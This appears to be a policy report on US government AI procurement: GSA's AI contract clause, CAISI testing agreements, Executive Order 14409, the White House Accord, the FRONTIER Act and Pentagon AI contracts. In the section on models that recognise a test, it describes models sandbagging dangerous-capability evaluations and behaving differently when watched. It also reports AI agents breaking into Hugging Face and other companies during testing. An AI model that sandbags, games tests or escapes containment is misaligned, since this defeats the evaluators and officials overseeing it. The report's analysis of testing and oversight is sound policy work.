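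Those terms are in clause 552.239-7001. GSA published the first version in March 2026 as *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026). After heavy criticism from industry, it published a revised draft on 17 June in *General Services Acquisition Regulation; Acquisition of Information and Communication Technology* (2026) and took comments until 3 August. It issued the final version on 28 September, and new GSA solicitations have had to include the clause since 19 October.

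Law firms' comparisons show how much GSA changed its AI contract clause between versions. *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (Mondaq, 2026) and *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) cover the June draft, and *GSA Issues Final Rule On Large Language Model Procurements* (Mondaq, 2026) covers the final version.

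| | March draft | June draft | Final clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Any contract for AI capabilities | Contracts in which an LLM processes government data, unless the LLM is incidental or part of a common commercial product | Purchases in which an LLM is a "material feature" and government data goes directly into it or comes out of it |
| Licence and refusals | Use for "any lawful Government purpose"; no refusals based on the supplier's discretionary policies | GSA retreats from the sweeping licence | A licence to use the LLM |
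| Neutrality | "Commercial efforts" to follow the two unbiased AI principles | Supplier must ensure development and monitoring in line with the principles | "Reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity |
| Incidents | Report within 72 hours, then daily updates | Reporting duty stays | Same deadlines for incidents that may affect government data; material breaches of the clause also reportable within 72 hours |
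| Model changes | Notice within 7 days of a change that materially weakens safeguards or increases bias | No change reported | 7-day notice stays; 30 days' warning before adding or replacing an LLM |
| Assessment | Government may test at any time with its own benchmarks | Unannounced tests; benchmarks disclosed only if the government acts against the supplier | Government may run automated tests |
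| Suspension | Until the supplier fixes the problem | Until the supplier fixes the problem | At any time |
| Costs after termination | "Reasonable" decommissioning costs, with no cap | A cap, with notice and time to cure before termination | At most 25% of the affected order |

The final clause is a "class deviation", a standing exception to GSA's own regulations. According to FedScoop's *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, it serves as policy until GSA withdraws it or completes a formal rulemaking, which has not happened yet. GSA could therefore drop the whole clause, including the right to test, without approval from Congress.

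#### Licence and refusals

The March draft would have had the greatest effect on developers' safeguards. It would have given the government a licence to use the model for any lawful purpose, irrevocable for the length of the contract, and would have overridden any conflicting terms of service. GSA said the ban on refusals would not require suppliers to retrain the model or alter its weights. Baker Botts therefore read the ban as aimed at safeguards outside the model itself, such as system prompts, filters and rules about permitted uses.

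Baker Botts also found the ban hard to reconcile with the rest of the draft. Developers often make a model refuse in areas where it cannot answer reliably, so removing those refusals could violate the duty to be truthful. A developer might also need the same safeguards to comply with European law.

The draft's last paragraph allowed the agency and the supplier to revise the licence in an individual order, including the ban on refusals, but not to change the government's right to assess the model. A developer with enough bargaining power could therefore have kept its usage policy, but would still have had to accept testing.

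GSA backed away from the licence in June. Legal 500's *GSA's New AI Contracting Clause* (2026) describes the final version only as a licence to use the LLM. Neither that article nor the reports by FedScoop and MeriTalk mention a ban on refusals, which they would very likely have mentioned if it were still in the clause. A developer can now apparently sell through GSA without giving up its own limits on use.

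#### Who the duties reach

The June draft would have bound developers more directly. Holland & Knight's *GSA Proposes Sweeping AI Data Safeguarding Rules For LLM Contractors* (2026) describes four sets of flow-down terms, including one for LLM developers. GSA dropped that structure in September. Under the final clause, a prime contractor passes duties only to subcontractors that handle government data while doing certain AI work, such as developing or operating the system. Nvidia's chief external affairs officer, Bruce Andrews, had argued over the summer that "obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship".

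That rule suits a clause about data, and by June GSA had put the word "Data" in the clause's title, but the rule is a poor fit for safety testing. When an agency uses a model on a cloud provider's servers, the provider may handle all the government's data while the developer sees none of it. The clause might then not apply to the developer, even though a full safety evaluation needs the developer's cooperation. The prime contractor remains responsible, but Legal 500 points out that the contractor may depend on the model's provider to learn about changes and incidents.

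#### Notice of new versions

OMB encouraged agencies to ask about new versions of a model, but GSA requires suppliers to give 30 days' notice before adding or replacing an LLM. They must also report within seven days any change that materially weakens safeguards or increases bias. In the March text, the seven days ran from when the supplier identified the change, so an agency could have been using the weakened model for some time before learning of it. The Energy Department asks suppliers to give notice before making a change.

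Notice gives an agency time to test a new version but does not require it to do so. The March draft also called for suppliers to make a reasonable effort to offer the old and new models side by side, for 30 days before a major replacement and 15 days before a minor one. Agencies could then have compared the two directly. According to Legal 500, the final clause requires a supplier to use its best efforts to provide access to the successor when a third-party provider retires a model.

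#### What remains of the neutrality terms

The final clause drops the ban on building in partisan judgments and most references to "unbiased AI principles". In FedScoop's *'Hallelujah': Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman welcomed the change, saying it reflected how unworkable the requirement was, "both technically and contractually". But suppliers must still provide documents and testing methods related to the principles on request, and the executive order still applies to agencies. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, expects the shorter version to do much less harm, but he thinks an administration with a political agenda could interpret "accuracy" and "objectivity" broadly.

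### The right to assess a model

Under the final clause, the government keeps the right to assess models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content" and any other factors it chooses. This term comes closest to making developers submit to safety evaluation. Its effect depends on when models are tested, who tests them and what happens to those that do badly.

To get the contract, a supplier must accept the government's right to test its system, but the system doesn't have to do well in the test. In the March text, the assessment applies to the system "as deployed and configured for government users", so it takes place after the purchase. This clause therefore doesn't stop a developer from winning the contract with a model that nobody in government has evaluated, and the government has no duty to run an assessment afterwards.

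The government runs the test itself, automatically and with its own benchmarks. The March draft required suppliers to provide the tools and interfaces for this. This avoids the main weakness of OMB's neutrality memorandum, which relies on suppliers' own reports. However, the deployed system has its safeguards on, and the clause does not appear to give GSA the right to demand a version without them. Automated scoring also works better for questions with known answers than for long trials in which experts watch whether a novice makes progress.

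The wording is still broad enough to cover a test of dangerous capabilities. GSA could ask a model several hundred chemistry questions as a "safety" test without asking the supplier to agree to anything new. It would need someone to write the questions and interpret the answers, and CAISI has that expertise.

GSA has not set a pass mark or defined "safety". In March it reserved the right to keep its benchmarks and methods secret and said only that it "may" share the results. Keeping the questions secret makes sense for the same reason as with DualChem, but because the standard is also undefined, a supplier may not be able to tell what its model failed or why. Baker Botts objected that suppliers could not challenge the method before the government acted.

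Corynne McSherry, legal director of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing for bias but says she does not know what "unsolicited ideological content" means. "Safety" is also vague, and putting the two in one list makes both harder to interpret. If a model declines to write about a contested medical treatment, officials might disagree about whether that is a sensible safeguard or ideology. The March draft would have put developers in a worse position, because a model could be marked down for safety if it answered a dangerous question and could breach the ban on refusals if it declined.

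The new wording on suspension makes the test less important. In June the government could suspend a model "until performance issues are satisfactorily addressed", which implied that there had to be an issue and that fixing it would end the suspension. Now it can suspend a model "at any time", even without a bad test result. That gives officials more power over a supplier, but a good result no longer protects the supplier much.

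### CAISI, GSA and the USAi platform

In March 2026, the month of the first draft clause, GSA signed its agreement with CAISI on evaluating models for USAi, GSA's platform for trying out models. USAi grew out of GSAi, a chatbot with models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google that GSA had given its staff a year earlier. GSA's chief AI officer, Zach Whitman, said in August 2025 that he wanted to help other agencies "make better buying decisions".

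CAISI supplies expertise in measurement, GSA runs the platform, and each agency chooses what to buy, so the agreement gives CAISI no power to block a purchase. A developer could still lose sales over a poor result, because an agency that sees it may pick a competitor, and GSA could apply the same methods under its assessment right and then suspend the model. Both responses are at officials' discretion, and officials may instead accept a mediocre score from a cheap and capable model. An agency can also buy from the Schedule without having tried the model on USAi. Cooperating with CAISI therefore probably raises a developer's chance of winning a contract only a little.

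GSA could go further without a new law. It could require a CAISI-designed evaluation before it lists a model, much as the government already requires independent checks of data security. MeriTalk reports that the final clause generally confines government data to agreed premises or services authorised under FedRAMP, unless the contracting officer agrees otherwise in writing. A supplier without the right authorisation can therefore be excluded.

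AI developers' response to FedRAMP shows how such a requirement can work in practice. Authorisation took a long time, so OpenAI and Anthropic reached agencies through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms while they waited for their own authorisation. This was legitimate because FedRAMP covers the security of the service that holds the data. The same route would not work for a safety test, because whether a model can guide a novice through a dangerous synthesis depends on the model and its safeguards, not on Amazon's security controls.

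### What happens when a supplier falls short

Suspension is the quickest remedy and the easiest for the government to use. The agency stops using the model without having to end the contract or prove a breach. If the agency pays by usage, the supplier's income from it also stops.

Termination takes longer. The executive order requires agencies to give a supplier reasonable time to fix a problem before charging it for decommissioning, and the June draft of the GSA clause added written notice and time to fix the problem before any termination for cause. Under the Energy Department's terms, the department sends a written notice, and the supplier must submit a plan and correct the problem at its own expense. If that fails, the department can withhold payment, switch off particular functions, record the failure in the supplier's past-performance evaluation or end the contract. A bad record may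 be the most serious of these for a regular government supplier, because other agencies consider past performance when choosing between bids.

The March draft would have made a supplier pay an agency's costs of removing a system (decommissioning costs) only if the agency terminated the contract for failure to comply with the unbiased AI principles, which address political slant. A model that failed an assessment on safety grounds could be suspended, but its supplier would not have owed decommissioning costs under this provision.

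The final clause caps the supplier's liability at 25% of the value of the affected task or delivery order, so a supplier could owe at most $500,000 on a $2 million order. That might hurt a small reseller, but it is negligible for a developer with billions in revenue. On a heavily discounted order, the maximum would be very small for any supplier.

Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment to the government can owe three times the damage plus a penalty for each claim. Private whistleblowers can sue on the government's behalf, and the law firm Baker Botts counts 1,297 new suits of this kind in the 2025 fiscal year. A false statement counts only if it is "material", which broadly means it could affect the government's decision to pay. Vought's memorandum tells agencies to identify its transparency requirements as "material to eligibility and payment",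 and the Energy Department's clause contains similar language. Baker Botts argues that each invoice a supplier sends while in breach could therefore become a separate false claim.

The risk is greatest for companies that sell other companies' models. Baker Botts gives the example of a 200-person firm that sells a document-analysis tool to the Department of Veterans Affairs. The firm is responsible for its AI provider's compliance with the clause, but its only contract with that provider is a set of non-negotiable online terms. GSA has since eased this burden somewhat by asking prime contractors for "best efforts" to vet their AI subcontractors.

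Baker Botts advises companies on such risks and was writing about the March draft, so its warning probably describes the worst case. The court decisions it cites also give suppliers some good defences. The Supreme Court held in 2016 that the test for materiality is "demanding" and that the government cannot meet it just by labelling a term material. In 2018 a lower court found a breach immaterial because the government knew about it and kept buying. Liability also depends on what the supplier actually believed when it made the claim, and it would be hard to show that a company knowingly failed to make "reasonable efforts" towards objectivity.

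A statement of fact is easier to check. If an agency made safety testing a material term and a supplier falsely certified that it had run a cyber evaluation, a whistleblower could show that the test was never run. The same law would be of little use against a supplier that ran the evaluation, honestly reported a worrying result and sold the model anyway.

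## Government testing before release, and its link to contracts

Civilian agencies mostly test a model after buying it. When the US government tests models before release, it uses separate, voluntary arrangements: agreements with CAISI and, since August 2026, a framework under Executive Order 14409. Several commentators expect these arrangements to become compulsory in practice for companies that sell to government. Public evidence shows that developers have been under pressure to cooperate, but the clearest examples involve export controls and direct requests, not purchase conditions.

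### CAISI's agreements with developers

OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first security testing agreements in August 2024, when CAISI was still called the AI Safety Institute. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI has since renegotiated both to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI.

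According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, CAISI can evaluate a model before and after its release and do other research with the developer. Some of the models it had tested by May were still unreleased. The tests cover capabilities that matter to national security, and evaluators from other parts of government can take part. The agreements also allow testing in classified settings, which is probably useful for weapons questions because the correct answers may be secret and most of a developer's staff could not lawfully see them.

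In return, the developer can learn about a weakness and fix it before customers or attackers find it (NIST writes of "driving voluntary product improvements"). It also gets a single point of contact in government for testing. NIST's announcement contains no promise of payment, certification or preference in contracts. It also doesn't mention any duty to act on the findings, so a developer could apparently receive a worrying result and release the model anyway.

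### Executive Order 14409, step by step

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026, about two months after Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had unusually strong hacking abilities. The text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Section 3 gave the Treasury, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security 60 days to set up a process that works roughly like this:

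1. **Benchmark.** The agencies develop a classified set of tests for advanced cyber capabilities and choose the score above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model".
2. **Request.** A developer with a model under development can ask the government whether it is covered.
3. **Decision.** The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science and technology adviser, the head of the civilian cyber defence agency CISA and, where appropriate, other defence officials.
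4. **Access.** The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
5. **Trusted partners.** The developer and the government together select organisations that will get the model early, partly so that critical infrastructure can improve its defences.

The benchmark measures only cyber capabilities. The order would not cover a model that was mediocre at hacking but very good at helping a novice make a nerve agent, although CAISI could still test it under its own agreements. The order also moves the main decision, whether a model is covered, from CAISI to the NSA, an intelligence agency inside the Department of Defense. The Commerce Department, acting through NIST, has only a consulting role. Ropes & Gray call this arrangement a significant institutional choice. It also means that the official who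 makes the decision works for a department that buys models.

The order leaves the threshold open, which the AI policy think tank IAPS calls one of the order's most consequential gaps. A developer that disagrees with the NSA has few ways to object. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) points out that the government has no deadline for answering and shares its assessments only "as appropriate", and that the order defines no standard for contesting a decision. Under its closing provisions, the order also creates no right that anyone can enforce in court.

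#### From 90 days to 30

The Register's *Trump's AI E-(I)-O could let feds pick winners and losers* says the cut from 90 days in the May draft to 30 in the final version appears to be the most significant change. At the illustrative rates used earlier for the cost of delay, the cut could save a developer more than $1.5 billion.

However, the 30 days end when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, not to the public. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) notes that the order contemplates this narrower release in place of an immediate public one. The order doesn't limit how long the partner-only stage lasts. A developer that gave the government the full 30 days and then gave partners another 30 would delay public release by 60 days, less any time it spent on preparations it had to make anyway.

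#### What the licensing disclaimer leaves out

The order's disclaimer of mandatory licensing, in section 3(c), limits only what officials can do under section 3. It leaves their powers under other laws unchanged. The Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, against Anthropic ten days after Trump signed the order.

The disclaimer also doesn't mention what the government buys. If an agency refused to buy any model that hadn't gone through the NSA's assessment, the developer could still release it to everyone else. Section 3(c) would therefore probably not prevent an agency from making the assessment a condition of purchase.

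Section 2 is the part of the order most closely related to purchasing. Under it, the Department of Homeland Security must make it easier for agencies, state and local authorities, and operators such as rural hospitals and community banks to get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models "where appropriate". This could bring developers customers, but the section doesn't require developers to join the voluntary process before those customers can get their models.

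### The August framework

A White House official said the framework was complete by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August, officials held staff-level meetings to go over it with companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three people familiar with the discussions as saying that only companies in the process would get the details. The framework was still unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026), and in mid-October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

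The framework's contents are therefore known only second-hand. Before the meetings, Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework was expected to mirror evaluations already under way. If so, developers that work with CAISI may find it familiar. Axios expected it to cover confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, all of which the order had asked for. Nvidia staff attended the meetings, and participants discussed open-source models, though Axios' sources did not elaborate.

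Outsiders don't know which models the framework covers, who the trusted partners are, or whether a foreign government can be a partner. If the framework restricted whom developers could share a covered model with, UK AISI might lose access to some of the models it most wants to test.

Semafor also notes that companies left out of the briefing could face a complicated choice about opting in. A company that hasn't seen the framework can't reliably estimate the burden of taking part.

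### Does selling to government depend on taking part?

Evidence that voluntary testing has become a de facto requirement for government suppliers could include a solicitation that accepts only models from participating developers, an official's statement that participation affects awards, or a company's loss of a contract after it declined testing.

The main public documents don't make participation in government testing a condition of sale. The executive order has no purchase condition, and NIST's announcement of the May agreements doesn't mention contracts. The civilian rules from OMB, GSA and the Energy Department don't require a test for dangerous capabilities before a sale. A link could still exist, because the August framework is secret and an agency could include such a term in an unpublished contract.

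Earlier purchasing decisions also count somewhat against the claim. GSA added Gemini to its Schedule in August 2025, nine months before CAISI announced its agreement with Google DeepMind, so an agreement was not necessary to get onto the Schedule. Anthropic had been working with CAISI under an agreement since 2024, but the Department of Defense, its largest government customer, still designated it a supply chain risk in February 2026 in a dispute over something else. Both decisions came before the order, so practice may have changed since.

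#### Expectations

Most of the support for the claim is predictions commentators made in the days and weeks after the order. Ropes & Gray wrote that the order's review periods and trusted-partner tier "could harden into de facto compliance expectations". WinBuzzer's *New Trump AI Executive Order Seeks Early Frontier Model Access* (2026) mentions possible "procurement pressure" on developers but doesn't cite a case of it. These predictions are reasonable, since a contracting officer choosing between two similar models has a reason to prefer the one that government experts have examined. But law firms often warn clients about possible requirements, many of which never appear.

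#### Pressure from outside purchasing

*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), published by the Center for American Progress, a progressive advocacy organisation, argues that the government already controls releases in practice. Two weeks after the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's models, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners whose participation it had shared with the government. OpenAI said publicly that the government had requested the limited release. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a broad launch.

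OpenAI's statement is good evidence that a government request can delay a major release, but weaker evidence about why OpenAI agreed. The center considers it certain that OpenAI had noticed what happened to Anthropic with the export controls and in the earlier dispute over its defence contract. That is plausible, but OpenAI could also have thought that a short preview was sensible for a model with strong cyber capabilities. The episode ended before officials had finished the framework, so it can't show how the framework works.

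A large developer therefore has strong reasons to cooperate even if it sells nothing to the government. If officials can interrupt its sales to everyone, the threat of losing a contract worth a fraction of a percent of revenue adds little pressure. A purchase condition could add more for a smaller supplier that depends on federal business, or under a future administration unwilling to use export controls against an American company.

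#### How an agency could create the link

An agency could fairly easily require bidders to offer a model that CAISI has evaluated, but the NSA's process would be harder to use. It is meant for models with advanced cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't suit a contract for a modest model to summarise medical files. The results are classified, so many contracting officers could not read them. A losing bidder can challenge an award, and the agency might struggle to defend a rejection based on a classified score. The easiest condition to enforce would be that the developer took part in the process, whatever the result.

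### Favouritism, retaliation and the appeal to developers

The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objects mainly to the secrecy. Londoño (2026), in *The White House’s Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation*, argues that an evaluation should give the public a second opinion on a developer's safety claims, which a secret one can't do. People may suspect that a developer's political connections, or lack of them, decided whether the government approved its model or blocked it, as it did with Anthropic's. Londoño accepts that officials should withhold details that would help an attacker, but sees no reason to hide the definition of a covered model or the criteria for judging it.

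The Center for American Progress explicitly raises the fear of retaliation. In its hypothetical cases, a president holds back one company's model while clearing one from a competitor in which he or his family has invested, or secretly demands changes to a model's political content before release. The center concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate. Still, both it and Cato, which usually disagree about regulation, want Congress to replace the current arrangement with a law.

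The same fear applies to purchasing. An agency that wanted to punish a developer could exclude it for failing a secret safety standard, and neither the developer nor the public could easily tell whether the reason was genuine. Published criteria would make such a pretext harder to use, and would also help honest officials, who otherwise can't prove they treated a company fairly.

Developers nevertheless have reasons to like the order. It states that it does not require licensing, limits the government's access to 30 days and calls for protection of their intellectual property. It also gives them a say in choosing the trusted partners, who may later become customers. OpenAI has asked policymakers to give CAISI more money and support, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Better-funded evaluators would probably cause fewer delays.

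### What testing before release can miss

#### Later versions and government-only versions

The order provides for one period of access before release and doesn't cover changes the developer makes to the model afterwards. CAISI's agreements allow assessment after release, but CAISI first has to learn about a change and decide whether it warrants a new test. The American AI Security Act would require a new NSA review after "substantial modifications", MeriTalk reports. Someone would have to decide how many small changes add up to a substantial one.

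A government customer may also use a version that the public never sees, perhaps with fewer refusals or a connection to classified data. A test of the public model's refusals may not apply to that version, even if the two share the same trained parameters. Connecting the model to military software can also give it opportunities to cause harm that it did not have in the laboratory. CAISI's agreements support classified testing, which would help, but NIST doesn't say whether CAISI tests the versions that agencies use.

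#### Too few testers

If CAISI did its 40 or so evaluations between its first agreements in August 2024 and May 2026, it completed about 23 a year. Its $10 million annual budget would allow at most roughly $440,000 for each, if it spent nothing on research, standards or its work with GSA. It has also lacked stable leadership. The Associated Press reports that its director lost the job within days of being hired in April and the replacement resigned after a few months.

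Methods for testing agents, models that carry out tasks in many steps, are still immature, so more money would not solve everything. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who studies these evaluations, told the Associated Press that earlier methods would check only whether an agent had booked the correct flight, for example. An evaluator who doesn't read every step can miss a serious mistake. But an agent can take thousands of steps, and reading them takes far longer than marking an answer.

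Private evaluators could do some of the testing, but Josh Gottheimer, the Democratic congressman who introduced the American AI Security Act, argues that they lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Taylor (2026), in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, also worries that the ability to check AI systems is growing more slowly than the systems' capabilities. Taylor, who established CAISI and now runs an AI company, wants public, standardised testing tools. An agency with few experts of its own could use them to compare bids.

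#### Models that recognise a test

A test can also mislead if the model can detect that it is being tested. It might refuse a dangerous request from an evaluator but later grant the same request from a customer. It might also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous capabilities, leading the developer and the government to underestimate those capabilities. Evaluators can make tests look more like ordinary use, compare several versions of a model, or examine its internal workings for signs of deception. Examining the internal workings requires more access than a buyer normally gets through a cloud provider or a reseller.

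A purchase condition might make the problem worse. If a low score on dangerous capabilities helps a developer win a contract, the developer gains from training that lowers the score, whether or not it makes the model safer. A secret test makes such training harder because the developer doesn't know exactly what to train for, but repeated testing gradually reveals its content.

#### Harm before anything is for sale

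The order and most purchase conditions apply to models that are nearly ready for release or already on offer, but some harm happens earlier. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) recounts that in July 2026 a large number of AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. The agents were OpenAI's, and Taylor notes that systems from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each hacked outside companies during testing.

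A safety test at the point of sale could not have prevented these break-ins, because they happened during testing. A buyer who wanted to reduce this risk would have to set conditions for the developer's conduct, such as how it isolates models under test and how quickly it reports an escape. GSA's clause requires suppliers to report incidents, but mainly those that may affect government data, so a developer might not have to report an agent that escaped from its laboratory and attacked another company.

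### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after a summer of such incidents, six AI companies and President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement. "Super intelligence" is the administration's preferred name for AI in general. Baker Botts lists the four layers of control that the companies agreed to set up:

1. controls during training and deployment that track cyber, biological and chemical risks and keep models from hacking other systems;
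2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. outside auditors who check them independently;
4. an independent committee of the board that reads the audit reports and makes sure the company acts on them.

The accord covers training, which the executive order mostly leaves out. It could also produce information continuously, while a test before release gives a result for only one point in time. But the accord has no enforcement mechanism, and Trump called it only "morally binding". An auditor could also confirm that a company's controls work as intended without measuring what the model can do.

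Its relation to government testing is unclear. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked the Associated Press what role government evaluators have if companies are meant to hire their own. Scott Kupor is vice chair of the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials that Trump created in October to coordinate AI policy. He has suggested that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*. The force has 120 days to produce a report, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), so it is due around the start of February 2027.

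An agency could make the accord's promises more binding without waiting for that report by requiring bidders to provide their latest outside audit and certify that it is genuine. A company that lied could then face a claim under the False Claims Act, whereas today it would mostly face embarrassment. The agency would still be relying on documents and on auditors the developer probably chose.

### The FRONTIER Act

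Congress could require testing directly. Republican Jay Obernolte, Democrat Lori Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act in the House on 23 July 2026. It would set rules for developers whether or not they sell to the government. The Act would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including those used for later substantial modifications, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office. A developer can estimate that figure before training starts, whereas under the executive order it finds out whether a model is covered only after the NSA has assessed what the model can do.

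The FRONTIER Act's duties would grow with the size of the developer. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, mentions model cards and risk-management frameworks among them. According to BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, the largest developers would also undergo ongoing assessments by licensed "independent verification organizations". These organisations would judge whether a developer's risk framework does enough to prevent catastrophe, a broader task than running one set of tests on one model. The bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas such as auditing and incident reporting.

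The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that poses "an imminent catastrophic risk", even one still in development or used only inside the company. No purchase condition discussed so far gives the government that power. The bill might have applied to something like the Hugging Face attack, although officials would have had to learn of the danger in time. *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the attack, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, wanted to add language on containing models and pushed for a committee to take up the bill in September.

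The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no further action as of early September. By mid-November it had 11 co-sponsors from both parties, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the current session ends in January 2027, it lapses and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it.

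Anthropic has meanwhile offered lawmakers its own draft bill. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the bill would require independent evaluation, but that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and the department would have to ask a federal judge to do so. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, calls the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Anthropic's wish to involve a judge is understandable, since in June the Commerce Department forced it, without asking a judge, to suspend its best models for nearly three weeks.

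## What US defence contracts require of AI suppliers

The Department of Defense needs models that run on classified networks, withstand attack and keep working during a war. But no published rule requires a supplier to pass a test for dangerous capabilities before selling the department a model. The known requirements mostly concern security, fitness for a particular mission, political neutrality and the government's control over the product. A Senate bill, S. 5601, would also require regular reports on how suppliers' models behave.

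### What the department buys

In 2025 the department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to four frontier developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and xAI. The contracts gave the department access to language models, AI agents and cloud infrastructure (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). The department later announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI tool for millions of service members, civilian employees and contractors.

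In May 2026 the US defence department announced agreements with eight companies to put their AI on its classified networks "for lawful operational use". The companies were OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Nvidia, SpaceX (which owns xAI) and Reflection, a start-up. Anthropic was not included because of its dispute with the department over military use. To Vima's *ΗΠΑ* (2026) lists seven, leaving out Oracle, and describes the agreements with Nvidia and Reflection as new relationships meant to bring in open-weight models.

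Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that open models often suit national security better because users can fully understand and easily adapt them. He overstates how well users can understand them, since publishing a model's parameters does not explain its behaviour. But open models are easier to test, and the developer cannot replace the buyer's copy with a new version.

### Prototype agreements

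Anthropic's 2025 award was a prototype agreement. The department normally makes such agreements under its "other transaction" authority, which lets it negotiate terms outside most of the federal procurement regulations. Those regulations supply many of the clauses in an ordinary purchase, and bidders can read the main terms in the solicitation. The two sides can write most of the terms of a prototype agreement themselves, so it requires safety testing only if they negotiate that requirement. The public may learn little about such an agreement beyond the supplier's name, the purpose and the maximum value. Public accounts of the May 2026 agreements do not include the type of contract.

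ExecutiveGov's *DOW Seeks AI Tools to Track Space & Missile Threats* (2026) reports that the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the military, asked companies for AI tools that combine video, radar and intelligence data. Companies submit proposals, and those selected pitch to the unit and demonstrate their tools in an unclassified test environment. If a prototype succeeds, the department may award a production contract without another competition. A safety test would probably have the most influence before that point, while the supplier still has rivals.

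The same solicitation requires the tool to display data or make it available for queries within five seconds of receiving it, with a target of two seconds. The department is evidently willing to set firm thresholds when it knows what it wants to measure.

The Pentagon would have to weigh any additional test against its desire for speed. Its *Acquisition Transformation Strategy* of November 2025 aims to cut procurement rules "down to only what is absolutely vital". Its AI strategy, issued in January 2026, emphasises rapid experimentation with leading commercial models and the removal of "bureaucratic barriers", according to Holland & Knight's *Department Of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda*.

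### Tests before military use

#### Security checks

Before the Pentagon uses an AI service, officials check that it will protect the department's data and systems. For example, MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. For proprietary software, teams may use only AI services with the department's formal cybersecurity approval. The supplier must guarantee that government data will not be used to train outside models and must let officials audit how staff use the service. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, review it for security flaws and subtle bugs, and record which models and versions they used.

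That record would help investigators if a version later proved faulty. But these checks do not measure whether the model could help an attacker build a cyber weapon. A military buyer may want that ability, so a high score on a test of hacking skill could help a developer win the contract. For such a buyer, the more useful safety questions are whether the model stays within its instructions and who can access it.

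#### Mission benchmarks

In March 2026 the department and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, asked industry for better ways to test models. ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals* (2026) describes the project, called Mystic Depot. It has two parts:

- **A harness.** This is software that connects to a model, runs tests and reports the results. It should support adversarial tests and tests of agents, and let the government assess newly released models.
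- **Benchmarks.** Suppliers must provide methods for identifying the abilities a mission needs, breaking them down into measurable tasks and scoring realistic scenarios. The benchmarks should work with unclassified, secret and top secret material, and should be hard to game.

The government would set the criteria and private companies would provide the tools. The project also aims to measure whether a person and a model working together do better than either alone. This matters for the military because an officer may accept a model's confident but wrong recommendation when they would not have made the same mistake unaided.

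Mission benchmarks could still address important safety questions, such as whether a model behaves unreliably in a particular job. Vincent mentions research in which models acting as military decision-makers under time pressure were biased towards rapid escalation and pre-emptive strikes. A benchmark for a planning assistant could present the assistant with a series of crises and compare how often it and experienced officers recommend force.

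A mission benchmark, like the tests that civilian agencies run, would not test whether a model helps with weapons. Mission benchmarks are also a poor fit for a general tool like GenAI.mil, because people will use it for thousands of different tasks. The voluntary tests by CAISI and the NSA are separate from the defence contracts.

#### Principles and intelligence agencies

The department also has ethical principles for AI from the first Trump administration, which cover testing as well as development and deployment. Its technology chief, Emil Michael, said in February 2026 that these still apply and that the department's own safeguards must override the company's, as reported in Washington Technology's *The Pentagon says it’s getting its AI providers on ‘the same baseline’* (2026). He gave the example of an AI agent that stopped working during military use because of safeguards its developer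 had built in.

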